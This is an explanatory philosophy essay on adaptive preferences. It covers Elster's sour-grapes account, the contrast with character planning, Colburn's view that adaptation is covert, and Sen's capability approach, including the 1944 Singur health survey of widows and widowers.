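# Adaptive preferences and transformative experience: when do changed preferences carry authority?

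## Preferences, and the authority they are supposed to have

Adaptive preferences are preferences that people form in response to limited options. Philosophers and economists argue about them because so much of ethics and public policy starts from what people want. According to one influential theory, a person's life goes well when they get what they prefer, and governments considering a new road often ask what people would pay for it. If circumstances shape what people want, it becomes less clear what satisfying those wants achieves. A related literature studies transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which can change what a person cares about in ways they could not have foreseen.

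Suppose a retired man rides the bus into town every day to see his friends, until the council cuts the service to one bus a week. He misses the daily trip and complains for some months, and then the complaints stop. Two years later he says that he likes being at home and that one outing a week is plenty. When the council surveys residents, he ticks the box for keeping the current timetable. He now gets what he wants. Is that enough for his life to be going well, or for the council to leave the timetable alone? The answer depends on which questions a person's preferences can settle.

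### Preference and utility

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, as when the man ranks a week with one trip above a week with seven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that such a ranking is subjective, meaning that it belongs to somebody, unlike the claim that one option is better. Strictly, a desire concerns one thing and a preference compares two, but the difference matters little in these debates, so "preference" here covers desires and aims as well.

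A person's feasible set consists of the options they can obtain. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by the choices people make from such sets, with no mention of mental states. That definition would miss the change in the man on the bus. He makes the same trip once a week before and after his change of heart, because the timetable allows nothing else. His ranking of an option outside the feasible set has changed, and his travelling cannot reveal that. So it makes sense to treat preferences as states of mind, as most economists now seem to do.

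Utility represents a ranking with numbers, giving a higher number to a preferred option. Just after the cut, the man ranked a daily bus above a weekly bus and a weekly bus above none. Ordinal utility records only that order, so the numbers 3, 2, 1 serve as well as 100, 2, 1. Cardinal utility also records how far apart the options are. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, worked out how to measure these distances with gambles. If "no bus" has the value 0 and "daily bus" the value 1, we can ask the man which gamble between those two he would find exactly as good as a weekly bus for certain. If he picks a 30 per cent chance of the daily bus and a 70 per cent chance of none, the weekly bus gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. Going from a daily to a weekly bus then lowers his utility by 0.7, more than twice the drop from losing the last bus.

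Two years later, the weekly bus has become his favourite and "no bus" is still his least favourite, so repeating the exercise gives the weekly bus a 1. The 0 and the 1 are a free choice each time, like the zero on the Celsius scale, and nothing in the gambles ties the earlier scale to the later one, so the move from 0.3 to 1 does not show a large gain in welfare. These utilities only restate his rankings and do not measure pleasure. Comparing the man's welfare before and after requires a further premise, and much of the dispute over changed preferences is about what that premise should be.

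Some changes of preference are only changes of belief. A person who buys fluoride toothpaste to prevent cavities, and then comes to doubt that it does, will switch brands without valuing anything differently. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists could explain a great deal, including addiction and fashion, in roughly this way, through changes in prices and incomes while underlying tastes stay the same. On their approach, the man might value company as much as ever but find the trip too costly. He should then want the daily bus back once the council offers it at the old fare, but he does not.

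### Welfare and autonomy

A person's welfare, or well-being, is what is good for them in itself, not just as a means to something else. Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into three kinds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* does: hedonist theories, on which only pleasure and pain matter; desire theories; and objective list theories, on which goods such as friendship or health benefit people whether or not they want them.

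The preference-satisfaction theory of welfare is the version of the desire theory that economists favor most. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) gives the standard definition, on which individuals are well off to the extent that their own preferences are satisfied. The philosopher Alexandra Zinke explains the technical sense of "satisfied" in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*. A preference that something be the case is satisfied exactly when it is the case, whether or not the person knows it or feels anything. If a father wants his estranged son to prosper, and the son prospers abroad, the father's life goes better on this theory even if he never hears of it, whereas a hedonist would see no benefit to him.

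Few philosophers defend the theory for every preference, since people want things out of ignorance or in a temper. The usual fix is to count the preferences a person would have under better conditions. Richard Arneson's formula, which Zinke quotes, asks what someone would want "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly" and without errors of reasoning. This deals with the person who drinks from a glass without knowing that it holds poison. It helps much less with the man on the bus, who remembers what daily trips were like, is calm, and has made no mistake in logic. Perhaps full information would bring the old afternoons back to him so vividly that he would want the trips again, but there is no easy way to find out what a person's idealised preferences are.

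Autonomy is governing one's life by preferences and values that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) contrasts such preferences with the product of "manipulative or distorting external forces". Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) distinguishes two values called autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a matter when they have the last word on it, and non-alienation when their own deep commitments determine how it goes. A person can have one without the other. If someone who has sworn off alcohol reaches for a glass in a weak moment, a friend who snatches it away makes the outcome fit that person's commitments but denies them the last word.

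### Four kinds of authority

A preference has authority when it carries weight in deciding what is good for the person or how others should treat them. That description covers four separate claims:

- Evidence: the preference is a sign of what is good for the person, as a patient's liking for one painkiller over another is a sign that it works better for them.
- Constitution: satisfying the preference is itself what is good for the person.
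- Protection: other people must not override the preference, and the consent that a person gives because of it releases others from duties they would otherwise have.
- Public weight: institutions should count the preference, for instance in a vote or a survey.

According to the preference-satisfaction theory, welfare consists in the satisfaction of preferences. One can reject this theory and still pay close attention to what people want. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that people often prefer things for reasons other than their own interest, and that false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them, so welfare cannot simply be preference satisfaction. This is a problem for cost-benefit analysis, in which governments add up what people would pay for a policy and treat the total as a measure of welfare. Hausman (2012),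 in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that policy should respond to preferences mainly because in some circumstances they are good evidence of what will benefit people. Where they are not, there is little reason to satisfy them. This standard is hard for adapted preferences to meet. If the man's answer to the survey changes with the timetable, it gives the council little evidence of what would benefit him.

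Protection has a different justification. On Enoch's account, consent has its power because autonomy is valuable. If a person's consent made no difference to what others may do to them, they would not be the author of their own life. This reason applies even when the person chooses badly.

Suppose a man with arthritis prefers a herbal tonic to the tablets his doctor recommends because he wrongly believes the tonic will cure him. His preference is poor evidence of what is good for him. On the more careful versions of the preference-satisfaction theory, getting the tonic does not benefit him either, since he wants it only as a means to less pain, and the pain continues. Yet his preference is still fully protected, in that nobody may force the tablets on him. A public health service that declines to pay for the tonic does not violate that protection, because refusing to fund a choice differs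 from overriding it. A preference can therefore be both misguided and binding, because the two descriptions concern different kinds of authority.

Several philosophers think the literature on adaptive preferences has conflated these kinds. Terlazzo (2015), in *Adaptive preferences*, distinguishes accounts meant as theories of well-being from political accounts, which are meant to help reduce oppression and are often less fully worked out. The two can differ about a case without either being wrong, if one concerns what benefits a woman and the other concerns what a state or a charity may do about it.

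### Why the origin of a preference matters

In *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster (1982) asks utilitarians, who judge actions and policies by the total welfare they produce, why the satisfaction of wants should be the standard of justice if people "adjust their aspirations to their possibilities". His example is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who considers only the fox's wants must conclude that keeping him from the grapes leaves him no worse off.

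Zinke states the problem in its most general form. A preference is satisfied when it matches the world, so you can satisfy it by changing either the world or the preference. If Ann would rather have an apple than the banana she is holding, you can give her an apple or make her like bananas more. The aim of maximising satisfaction does not by itself favour giving her the apple. John Rawls reached the same conclusion in 1982, observing that someone who cared only about overall satisfaction would have to be ready to abandon "attachments and loyalties" whenever new ones promised more of it.

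Suppose each preference has a strength, and a person's welfare is the sum of the strengths of their satisfied preferences minus the sum of the strengths of their frustrated ones. If the man's wish for a daily trip has strength 5, he goes from +5 to −5 when the council cuts the bus. The council can return him to +5 by bringing back the bus. It can also run a campaign on the pleasures of home until he loses the old wish and acquires a wish of strength 5 to stay in, which also takes him to +5 and probably costs less. If the campaign produces a wish of strength 8, he ends up better off, by this measure, than he was before the cut.

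Zinke takes this to its extreme with a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all its user's unsatisfied preferences and creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever happens to be the case. If Ann is connected and the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, she becomes passionately glad that it did. Total satisfaction could hardly be higher, so a utilitarian of this kind would have a duty to connect everybody. Derek Parfit's 1984 version is less fanciful. Someone injects you with an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and then keeps you amply supplied. Each dose satisfies a strong desire, but it is hard to believe that your life has improved.

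Zinke argues that people's preferences about their own preferences would not block the machine. If Ann wants nobody to tamper with what she wants, the machine can change that higher-order preference first. By the time it changes her lower-order preferences, she no longer objects.

Zinke gives two cases, though, in which changing a person's preferences looks like the right way to satisfy them. A teenage daughter longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't fix, and her parents do well to interest her in painting or sport. A couple can afford one honeymoon, she wants the mountains and he wants the sea, and both can be pleased only if one comes to share the other's preference. Zinke therefore considers a rule that we should satisfy people's actual preferences first, and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. The rule gives sensible results for the daughter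 and the machine. But Zinke sees no way to justify it on utilitarian grounds, because favouring the preferences people already have seems to require an appeal to autonomy, or to a person's being the author of their own wants, and a theory that values only satisfaction has no natural place for either.

Another weakness of the rule is that "actual" means actual at the time someone applies it. In the month of the cut, the rule requires the council to restore the service. Two years later the man prefers one bus a week, and the same rule protects that preference, even though the cut produced it.

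Philosophers who ground protection in autonomy have a version of the same problem. Enoch's example is John Stuart Mill, who strongly condemned polygamy among the Mormons but ruled out forcible interference by the state because the practice was "voluntary on the part of the women concerned in it". Enoch objects that Mill treated the women's consent as settling the matter, without asking about the conditions that shaped their will. He does not claim that the state should have intervened, which he thinks is a tricky question.

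### Where a test can look

If some changed preferences carry authority and others do not, something must distinguish them. One candidate is the person's own approval. On an endorsement test, the man's liking for home has authority if, on reflection, he is content to have that liking (a second-order preference). This test is appealing because nobody else judges him, but whatever changed the liking may also have changed the approval.

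Under a historical test, a preference's authority depends on how the person came to have it. Richard Pettigrew's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) gives a case that seems to call for such a test. A host offers a visitor an ornament from her bookshelf. She is extremely altruistic because her family punished her as a child whenever she sought anything for her own enjoyment. She really has the preference, she endorses it, and there is nothing wrong with altruism. Pettigrew still thinks the visitor does some wrong by taking the ornament, though less than if he had threatened her. Neither a lack of endorsement nor the content of the preference can explain that wrong, which leaves the preference's history. Pettigrew adds that outside influence alone can't be enough, since it shapes nearly every preference anyone has. A historical test therefore has to specify which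 influences undermine a preference's authority.

Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the standard examples are troubling, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. Those who agree may prefer a substantive test, which examines what the person prefers or the social position they prefer it from. A preference for being at home seems harmless, but a preference for never leaving the house without a husband's permission might fail such a test, however the person came to have it. The drawback is that someone has to decide which preferences are acceptable.

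The remaining place to look is the same person at another time. Two years ago the man would have ticked a different box, and the question is whether that earlier ranking still has a claim on the council or whether what he says now replaces it. Pettigrew's other case makes this harder. Holt has never wanted children and has one only because a partner and a punishing society insist. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees the work, so that imaginative play, which once seemed dull and repetitive, becomes a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew holds that the consent is fully effective, even though the original pressure was unjust, because Holt's preferences changed through sustained attention to the work itself, which left Holt room to judge. But the earlier Holt had also made a judgement, and it was against having children.

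## Sour grapes and deliberate character planning

Elster's fox wants less because he can get less. A Stoic philosopher who trains himself out of wanting money also comes to want less, and people tend to admire him for it. In much of his account of adaptive preferences, Elster tries to explain how the two differ. He set out the account in an essay for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), and a slightly different version became the title chapter of his 1983 book, *Sour grapes*.

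Wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with, and Elster describes two ways out. One is adaptive preference formation, in which a person's wants drift toward what is feasible without the person intending or noticing it. Elster compares the process to a drive and suggests that one possible mechanism is the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash. The other is character planning, in which a person sees that they are frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change what they want, acting on a second-order preference. Both processes end with wants that match the person's options, so the match alone cannot show which one took place. Elster therefore tries to isolate adaptation by comparing it with things that resemble it.

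### What adaptation is not

Elster's example of learning comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A farm labourer earns less than he would in a city factory but would rather stay in the countryside. If he moved, he might come to prefer the city, and Sen thought a government should consider this when deciding how much weight to give his present reluctance. For Elster, that weight depends on why the preference would change. If it changed because the labourer learned what city life was like, going back to the farm would not by itself restore his old preference. If he merely resigned himself to the city, going back would restore it. In that case he would come to prefer whichever place he lived in, so his rankings would give the government no reason to favour either.

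Elster admits that reversibility is an imperfect sign, since addictions can be irreversible too. To apply it to the man on the bus, the council would have to run the daily service again for some months. If his old liking for the trip came back, he had probably adapted. If he kept to one outing a week, he might have learned that he enjoys being at home, or he might have formed a habit that he can't break. Elster thinks that preferences based on learning deserve more weight than untested ones, and he considers a policy of letting people try alternatives before they commit themselves. But he doubts that it would be wise to take this very far. People who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would be better informed when choosing between town and country, but they would have less character.

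Precommitment means deliberately restricting one's own options. Some couples marry so that they cannot easily leave each other on a whim. They limit their options because of their preferences, whereas in adaptation limited options change the preferences. Other couples refuse to marry, to be sure that their love is not an adaptation to being unable to leave. The two processes can mix, because a restriction may come to sustain the preference that led to it. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, gives the example of a soldier who asks to go to the front, hoping that combat will make him braver. He narrows his options so that his character will adapt to them.

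Adaptation also differs from deliberate manipulation by other people. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued that the greatest power over others is the power to give them the desires you want them to have. Elster doubts that rulers can usually do this on purpose. He draws on the historian Paul Veyne's work on classical antiquity, where subjects often came to glorify their rulers. The subjects' contentment suited the rulers, but Elster explains it by its benefit to the subjects, who would have found constant frustration intolerable. He condemns deliberate manipulation of wants, where it does occur, as an offence against autonomy.

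Wishful thinking changes what a person believes about their situation, while adaptation changes how they value it. An employee who misses a promotion may wrongly tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking. He may decide that the top job was not worth having, which is adaptation. Or he may reorganise his life to enjoy the leisure that a lesser post allows, which is character planning.

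By this standard the fox is a slightly inaccurate example of an adaptive preference, as Richard Holton remarks in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour grapes*. The fox is mistaken because the grapes are not sour, whereas a fox who simply stopped wanting grapes would not be mistaken about anything. Bovens (2021), in *Self-Management*, finds that the fox's response varies between versions of the fable. In the Latin version by Phaedrus he thinks that the grapes are unripe. In a nineteenth-century English version he has lost his taste for grapes altogether, and in another he declares them unfit for a gentleman. Bovens calls this last response a change of frame, meaning that the fox attends to a different aspect of the same thing. A smoker who finds the shop shut and reflects that cigarettes are bad for him, which he already knew, has also changed frame.

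The difference between beliefs and wants matters for how a utilitarian should treat frustration. *The American Soldier* (1949) found more discontent about promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were better. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes. Elster suggests that good chances of promotion may instead have released the soldiers from adapted wants, so that they began to want what they had previously put out of mind. A utilitarian might dismiss frustration that comes from irrational hopes, but would find it much harder to dismiss frustration that comes from wanting more.

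The opposite of adaptation is wanting things because one cannot have them. Elster's example is a person who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. Mongin points out that this person can always move, so the feasible set stays the same and only his location changes. A better example would be the saying that the grass is greener on the other side of the fence.

Elster considers these counteradaptive preferences less of a problem for ethics than adaptive ones, because a person who loses them gains in both autonomy and welfare. Release from adaptive preferences can increase a person's autonomy while making them less satisfied. Elster illustrates the harm counteradaptive preferences do with a case from the economist von Weizsäcker. A man obsessed with novelty always wants more of whichever of two goods he has less of. He starts with ½ unit of one and 1½ of the other,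 and swaps them for ¾ and ½, then for ¼ and ¾, then for ⅜ and ¼. Each swap gives him more of the scarcer good, but his total falls from 2 units to 0.625.

### Two tests

Direct evidence of how a want formed is usually unavailable, so Elster looks for signs of adaptation in a person's options and rankings.

Elster first proposes testing whether a person is free to do otherwise. Suppose a woman worships every week, could stay away without penalty, and knows that she could. Then a lack of alternatives cannot explain her wish to worship. Unfulfilled wants are also evidence, because someone who wants many things they cannot have has evidently not adjusted their wants to what is available. When he turns from freedom to welfare, Elster makes the claim probabilistic. The larger the set of feasible options, and the further a person's wants extend beyond it, the less likely it is that the set has shaped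 those wants.

A want can pass this test without being autonomous, since some other disreputable process may have produced it. The test also seems to miss earlier adaptation. If the council restores the daily bus, the man is free to travel or to stay at home, and he knows it, but he came to like staying at home during the years when he had little choice. Elster concludes his essay by arguing that ethics needs the history of people's wants, which a test based only on present options leaves out.

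His other test allows for character planners, who may want exactly what they have and yet be autonomous. Let R₁ and R₂ be a person's rankings when facing the feasible sets S₁ and S₂. Elster suggests, "quite tentatively", that if the preferences are autonomous there will be no options x and y such that the person strictly prefers x to y in R₁ and y to x in R₂. A strict preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a strict preference, but no strict preference may reverse. If the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries before giving up on the grapes, he should still do so afterwards. A planner has reason to make finer distinctions among the options that remain and to stop making them among those that are gone, but losing the grapes gives the fox no reason to reorder the berries.

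Elster's other example is set in a concentration camp. A free man would rather be a civilian than a prisoner, and a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp, where he can only be a prisoner or a guard, he comes to rank guard first, civilian second and prisoner last. His preferences fail the test because guard has moved from last to first. If he had become indifferent between being a civilian and being a prisoner, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have taken this as evidence of "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

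But learning can reverse preferences too. A labourer who preferred the country may try the city and find that he loves it, and Elster thinks his new preference is the one that should count. Recovery from adaptation can also reverse preferences. Suppose the fox really has come to rank grapes below strawberries, and then a branch sags within reach and he prefers grapes again. A reversal suggests that something is wrong with one of the two rankings but does not identify which.

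The test also passes some cases it should fail. Suppose the man on the bus never came to like staying at home, but just stopped caring whether he went into town. The test permits this shift from strict preference to indifference, even though he didn't plan it. The camp prisoner's indifference could likewise come from exhaustion, and his ranking of the options would still match the Stoic's. Elster himself says that, in general, we can distinguish adaptation from planning only by looking at how the want was actually formed.

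### The Industrial Revolution

Historians have long disagreed about whether industrialisation made people in Britain better or worse off between 1750 and 1850. They usually look at wages, mortality and employment. Elster also asks what happened to people's wants, and uses this question to argue against utilitarianism.

Let x be pre-industrial society, y the industrial society that replaced it, and z a possible society with more industry, whose benefits are larger or reach more people. Suppose industrialisation changes what people want. The numbers below are illustrative totals of satisfaction in each society, measured by the old wants and by the new.

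| | x (before) | y (after) | z (more industry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pre-industrial wants | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| With industrial wants | 3 | 7 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people live in x, the society they like best, and their total utility is 10. Afterwards it is 7, and they wish for z, a society they don't have. If someone returned them to x with their new wants, they would be miserable, and the total would be 3. Elster finds this a plausible story about progress.

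An ordinal utilitarian knows only that the old wants rank the societies x, y, z and the new wants rank them z, y, x. Neither ranking shows which should prevail, so the ordinal utilitarian can't recommend anything. A cardinal utilitarian, who believes that totals are comparable across the two rows, must conclude that industrialisation was a change for the worse, because people had 10 before and have 7 now.

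Elster thinks this verdict is wrong. He argues that the people in y are frustrated because they have stopped adapting to a narrow life and begun to want more. If autonomy has any importance of its own, he argues, the smallest loss in welfare cannot always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. We would not want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, and he sees adaptation as a way for people to tranquillise themselves. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who judged pre-industrial life cosy but "not worthy of human beings". Elster does not claim that frustration is good in itself, or that wanting ever more goods is always liberating. He thinks it becomes an addiction past some point, but he does not believe that the early stages of industrialisation had reached that point.

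The argument depends on the claim that the new wants are more autonomous than the old, but Elster's tests give conflicting results. One counts in favour of the new wants, because people in y like z best and cannot have it, so their wants extend beyond their options. However, they used to prefer x to y and now prefer y to x, and Mongin observes that the other test forbids exactly this reversal. Elster could reply that he needs the reversal test only where a person's favourite option is feasible, but he states it as a general condition on autonomous preferences.

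Mongin also questions the top row of the table. To fill it in, villagers in 1750 would have to evaluate an industrial society that none of them had seen. He has a similar worry about the civilian who ranks the lives of prisoners and guards. Shoppers can plausibly rank goods they can't afford, but it is less clear that people can rank whole ways of life that don't yet exist. The cardinal utilitarian has an advantage here, because comparing 10 with 7 requires each generation to evaluate only the conditions it lives in.

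A utilitarian can also dispute the total of 7 for y. Some of the discontent there may come from unfounded hopes of getting rich, and utilitarians who count only informed preferences might reasonably discount it. If false hopes lower satisfaction by 4 units, the total in y would have been 11 with realistic expectations, and the utilitarian would favour industrialisation after all. Elster doubts that the acceptability of a moral theory should depend on facts of this kind, and he thinks that even a realistic, modest chance of getting ahead can make people acutely dissatisfied. But he says that he has "less than perfect confidence" in both answers and that there is a gap in his argument.

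His first answer is better, because a merely possible case is enough to show that satisfaction and autonomy can diverge. The bigger gap is that Elster cannot say what makes a want autonomous. He can list many processes that produce non-autonomous wants, but he won't claim that a want is autonomous just because none of them shaped it. In the 1983 book he settles for treating autonomy as "a mere residual", what is left after removing the wants shaped by those processes. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, because Elster condemns adaptation for undermining autonomy and then explains autonomy partly as the absence of adaptation.

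### Where the line falls

The same gap makes it hard for Elster to explain why character planning is better than adaptation. Colburn finds three ways of distinguishing the two in Elster's work and rejects them all.

Elster sometimes calls adaptation a purely causal process, in contrast to conscious planning. But planning also has causes, unless planners can somehow escape physical determinism, which Elster does not try to show. He also says that adaptation happens behind a person's back. But so do hunger and sleepiness, and only a very strict idea of autonomy would cast doubt on every wish to eat. Finally, he says that drives shape adaptive preferences while second-order preferences shape planned ones. Colburn replies that a woman who is always hungry may deliberately teach herself to like cheap food so that she can eat more, which looks like planning even though ordinary appetite motivates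 it. A second-order preference can also be an adaptation itself. Marilyn Friedman describes a wife whose upbringing taught her obedience and who wants to have only obedient wants. This case is also a problem for tests based on a person's approval of her own preferences.

Elster offers some looser signs. Adaptation tends to overshoot, so that people want even less than they could get. It also usually downgrades what is out of reach, whereas planning upgrades what is available. A man in a less than perfect marriage may dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he may cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. The difference is recognisable, but Mongin notes that ordinary utility theory cannot express it. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so the scale cannot show whether he now values his wife more or the other women less.

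Conscious plans often work through unconscious means. Bovens describes someone who dislikes dry white wine but wants to join his friends' tasting evenings. He signs up, acts as if he likes the wine, and may find after enough pleasant company that he does. He chose the goal, but repeated exposure changed his taste, much as it would have without a plan. Planning also has limits. A person cannot become spontaneous by trying hard to be spontaneous, for example, and Elster came to think that his earlier work had been too enthusiastic about planning.

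Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that the two differ in their results, since planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. As Colburn summarises the proposal, people with sour grapes change their ranking of particular options without rethinking which types of option they favour, while planners can revise the reasons behind the ranking. Suppose a woman who has always preferred large firms to small ones fails to get a job at a large firm and joins a small one. She now says that her job is better than the one she missed. If she would still choose large firms in general, and for the old reasons, her view of these two jobs no longer fits her general preference or her reasons for it. A planner would have considered what small firms have to offer and learned to care about it.

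According to Colburn, Zimmerman (2003) objects in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* that the content of preferences is the wrong place to look and that the proposal neglects important kinds of adaptation. One such kind might be an adaptation so thorough that the woman's general views change along with her view of the two jobs, without her noticing. Her preferences would then be coherent, so a coherence test would be most likely to reject the preferences of people who had adapted only partly.

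Zimmerman shows that planning can go wrong even when it is fully conscious. A person may intentionally adopt a strategy of self-abnegation, resigning themselves to an oppressive necessity, and he thinks this can compromise their autonomy just as sour grapes can. A political prisoner who will probably never be released might work every day for years to stop wanting to see his children. He knows what he is doing and why, and he fits Elster's description of a character planner, yet it would be strange to conclude that keeping him from his children no longer harms him. Zimmerman contrasts this sort of resignation with character building, in which a person's own values guide the change, though he adds that exactly how the two differ remains unclear.

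### Is hiddenness the fault?

Colburn repairs Elster's account by making more precise the idea that something happens behind the person's back. He proposes that autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for oneself, a person must be disposed to endorse the value on reflection, and nothing may undermine the independence of that reflection. Covert influence undermines that independence. An influence is covert when it explains a person's preference only as long as the person is unaware that it does.

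He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema inserts single frames of ice cream into a film, and people in the audience start to want some. If asked why, they would talk about how good ice cream is. If someone tells them about the frames, they may find they have other reasons for wanting ice cream, which then explain the preference. Or they may disown the desire and feel it as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold.

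This gives sensible results where Elster's versions did not. Hunger is not covert, because a person can know that an empty stomach explains their wish for lunch and still wish for it. Character planning isn't covert either, because planners shape their preferences knowingly. But the fox cannot keep avoiding the grapes for being sour once he realises that his only reason for thinking so is that he can't reach them.

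That last argument is convincing, but it is about a belief. By Elster's classification, a fox who wrongly thinks that the grapes are unripe is engaged in wishful thinking, which unsurprisingly doesn't survive the discovery that it is wishful. A fox who has simply lost his taste for grapes could learn the reason and still not want any. Bovens has a friend who always flew from New York to Boston until her company made her take the train. She might say openly that she had no choice, got used to the train and now prefers it. If so, she knows why she prefers the train and still prefers it. Colburn holds that adaptation is always covert. If he is right, the friend has not adapted, and neither has the man on the bus if he can say the same about his timetable. Much of what worried Elster about satisfied wants would then not count as adaptation.

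Colburn could answer that once people know the cause of a preference and are content with it, the preference is their own. This is plausible about trains. In harder cases it matters when they find out. Someone might tell the man in the bus example that he likes being at home because his bus service was cut, and see whether he changes his mind. But he would hear this while the bus still ran only once a week. Missing his friends would be as painful as before, so he would have the same motive for not wanting the trip.

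The political prisoner is a more serious difficulty because nothing about his resignation is covert. Colburn can consistently say that something else is wrong with it, since he claims only that covert influence destroys independence, not that its absence guarantees independence. Still, if an openly chosen resignation can lack authority, covert influence is at most one of several reasons a preference can lack it.

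Perhaps the more basic fault is that the limits on a person's options, rather than the merits of those options, explain what they prefer. This would cover the fox, the friend on the train and the prisoner, whether or not they know about it. But it would also cover a pianist who loses the use of a hand and decides to become a composer, and few people would doubt that her new ambition is her own. The obvious difference is that she still cares about music and has found another way to pursue it, while the prisoner has suppressed something he cared about. That is close to Zimmerman's idea of a change guided by one's own values, and it needs an account of which values are a person's own.

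## Preferences adapted to oppression and deprivation

The political prisoner who no longer wants to see his children has lost something important, whether or not he knows how it happened. Elster leaves this loss out of his account because he looks only at the process behind a want. Writers on poverty and on the oppression of women have mostly cared less about whether a person's wants changed without their noticing than about whether the person has come to accept conditions that are bad for them.

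### Satisfaction among the deprived

Ingrid Robeyns describes the broader concept in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. In the most general sense, adaptation occurs when a person's view of their own well-being is out of line with their objective situation, and the usual worry is that deprived people have grown used to very little. Elster's fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but the broader concept also covers a woman who has never known a home without violence and so has no earlier want to give up. It applies whether or not she knows why she expects so little. But identifying a mismatch requires a standard of how well a person's life is really going, which Elster's concept did not need.

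The economist Amartya Sen did much to bring about this change. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, asks whether any of the things economists call utility (pleasure, the fulfilment of desire, or choice) can measure how well someone lives. He objects to pleasure as a measure by imagining a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. It is hard to believe that this man is doing well just because he is satisfied. Sen objects to the fulfilment of desire because circumstances affect what people dare to want. The "tamed housewife" and the "hopeless destitute" want little, so it takes little to fulfil their desires.

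Suppose we measured welfare by the share of a person's desires that are fulfilled. A landowner who wants twenty things and gets twelve would score 60 per cent, while his labourer, who wants four and gets three, would score 75 per cent. On this measure, a government that set out to help the worse off would have to help the landowner. Sen objects that such comparisons are distorted, not that they are impossible.

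Sen points out that people can still value something they have learnt to be happy without. Deprived people who have no hope of getting a thing may stop desiring it for fear of disappointment, though they would still value it on what he calls "serious and fearless reflection". So Sen's labourer may differ from Elster's fox, whose ranking has changed. The labourer may rank things as he always did but no longer have the courage to want what he values.

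### The widows of Singur

The best-known evidence comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 45.5 per cent described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Of the widows, 2.5 per cent said they were ill and none said "indifferent", although widows were traditionally the worst-off group in society and lacked basic nutrition. *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy* (Karavolas 2017) takes these figures from a 1987 book by Sen. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap 2017) places the survey in the village of Singur in West Bengal and identifies it as the country's first public health survey. The full report is Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949).

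Adaptation may not explain all of this striking gap, because widows and widowers also differ in other ways. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, reports that about 55 per cent of Indian women over sixty are widows, while only about 15 per cent of the men are widowers, partly because husbands are on average six years older than their wives. If the same was true in 1944, many of the widows in Singur may have been younger than the widowers. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that in Indian household surveys one member of a household may answer for another. If a brother-in-law answered for a widow, the figures would reflect how little he noticed about her health rather than how she saw it herself.

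Later data partly support Sen. He observed in 2002 that Kerala, the Indian state with the highest literacy and the longest lives, also had by far the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, with poor schools and clinics, had one of the lowest. The United States had a higher reported rate than Kerala. Sen argued that people with more education and better health care are better at recognising their own illnesses. Srinivasan and colleagues find that the states kept roughly these positions in surveys from the 1950s to 2014. Among individuals, though, worse-off people mostly report more illness, as their own analysis of the 2014 survey found. They also cite a 2009 analysis in which the odds of reporting an illness were about one and a half times as high for people with no schooling as for people with more. In a national survey of 2004, older widows reported about 13 per cent more illness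 than older widowers.

So deprivation does not generally stop people from reporting that they are ill. It may where a whole community has had little contact with doctors, as was probably true of Singur in 1944, but the widowers there presumably had little contact with doctors either, and nearly half of them complained of poor health.

Karavolas objects that the survey isn't evidence of adapted preferences. The widows were mistaken about their health, much as one version of the fox is mistaken about whether the grapes are ripe. They did not prefer being ill to being healthy. The objection gives some reason to doubt that the most famous statistic in the literature on adaptive preferences is about preferences, but it does not weaken Sen's main argument, which depends only on the claim that people's reports about themselves can be a poor guide to how they are doing.

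### Capabilities

Sen instead looks at what people can do and be. He calls achievements such as being well nourished or appearing in public without shame "functionings", and the ability to achieve them "capabilities". Counting possessions is not enough, because people differ in what they can do with them. Suppose A is richer than B and eats more, but is more undernourished because of a parasitic disease and a faster metabolism. Sen thinks it obvious that A has the lower standard of living.

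Capabilities matter as well as functionings because two people can be in the same state but have very different options. A poor woman who is starving and a religious man who is fasting may be equally undernourished, but only he could choose to eat.

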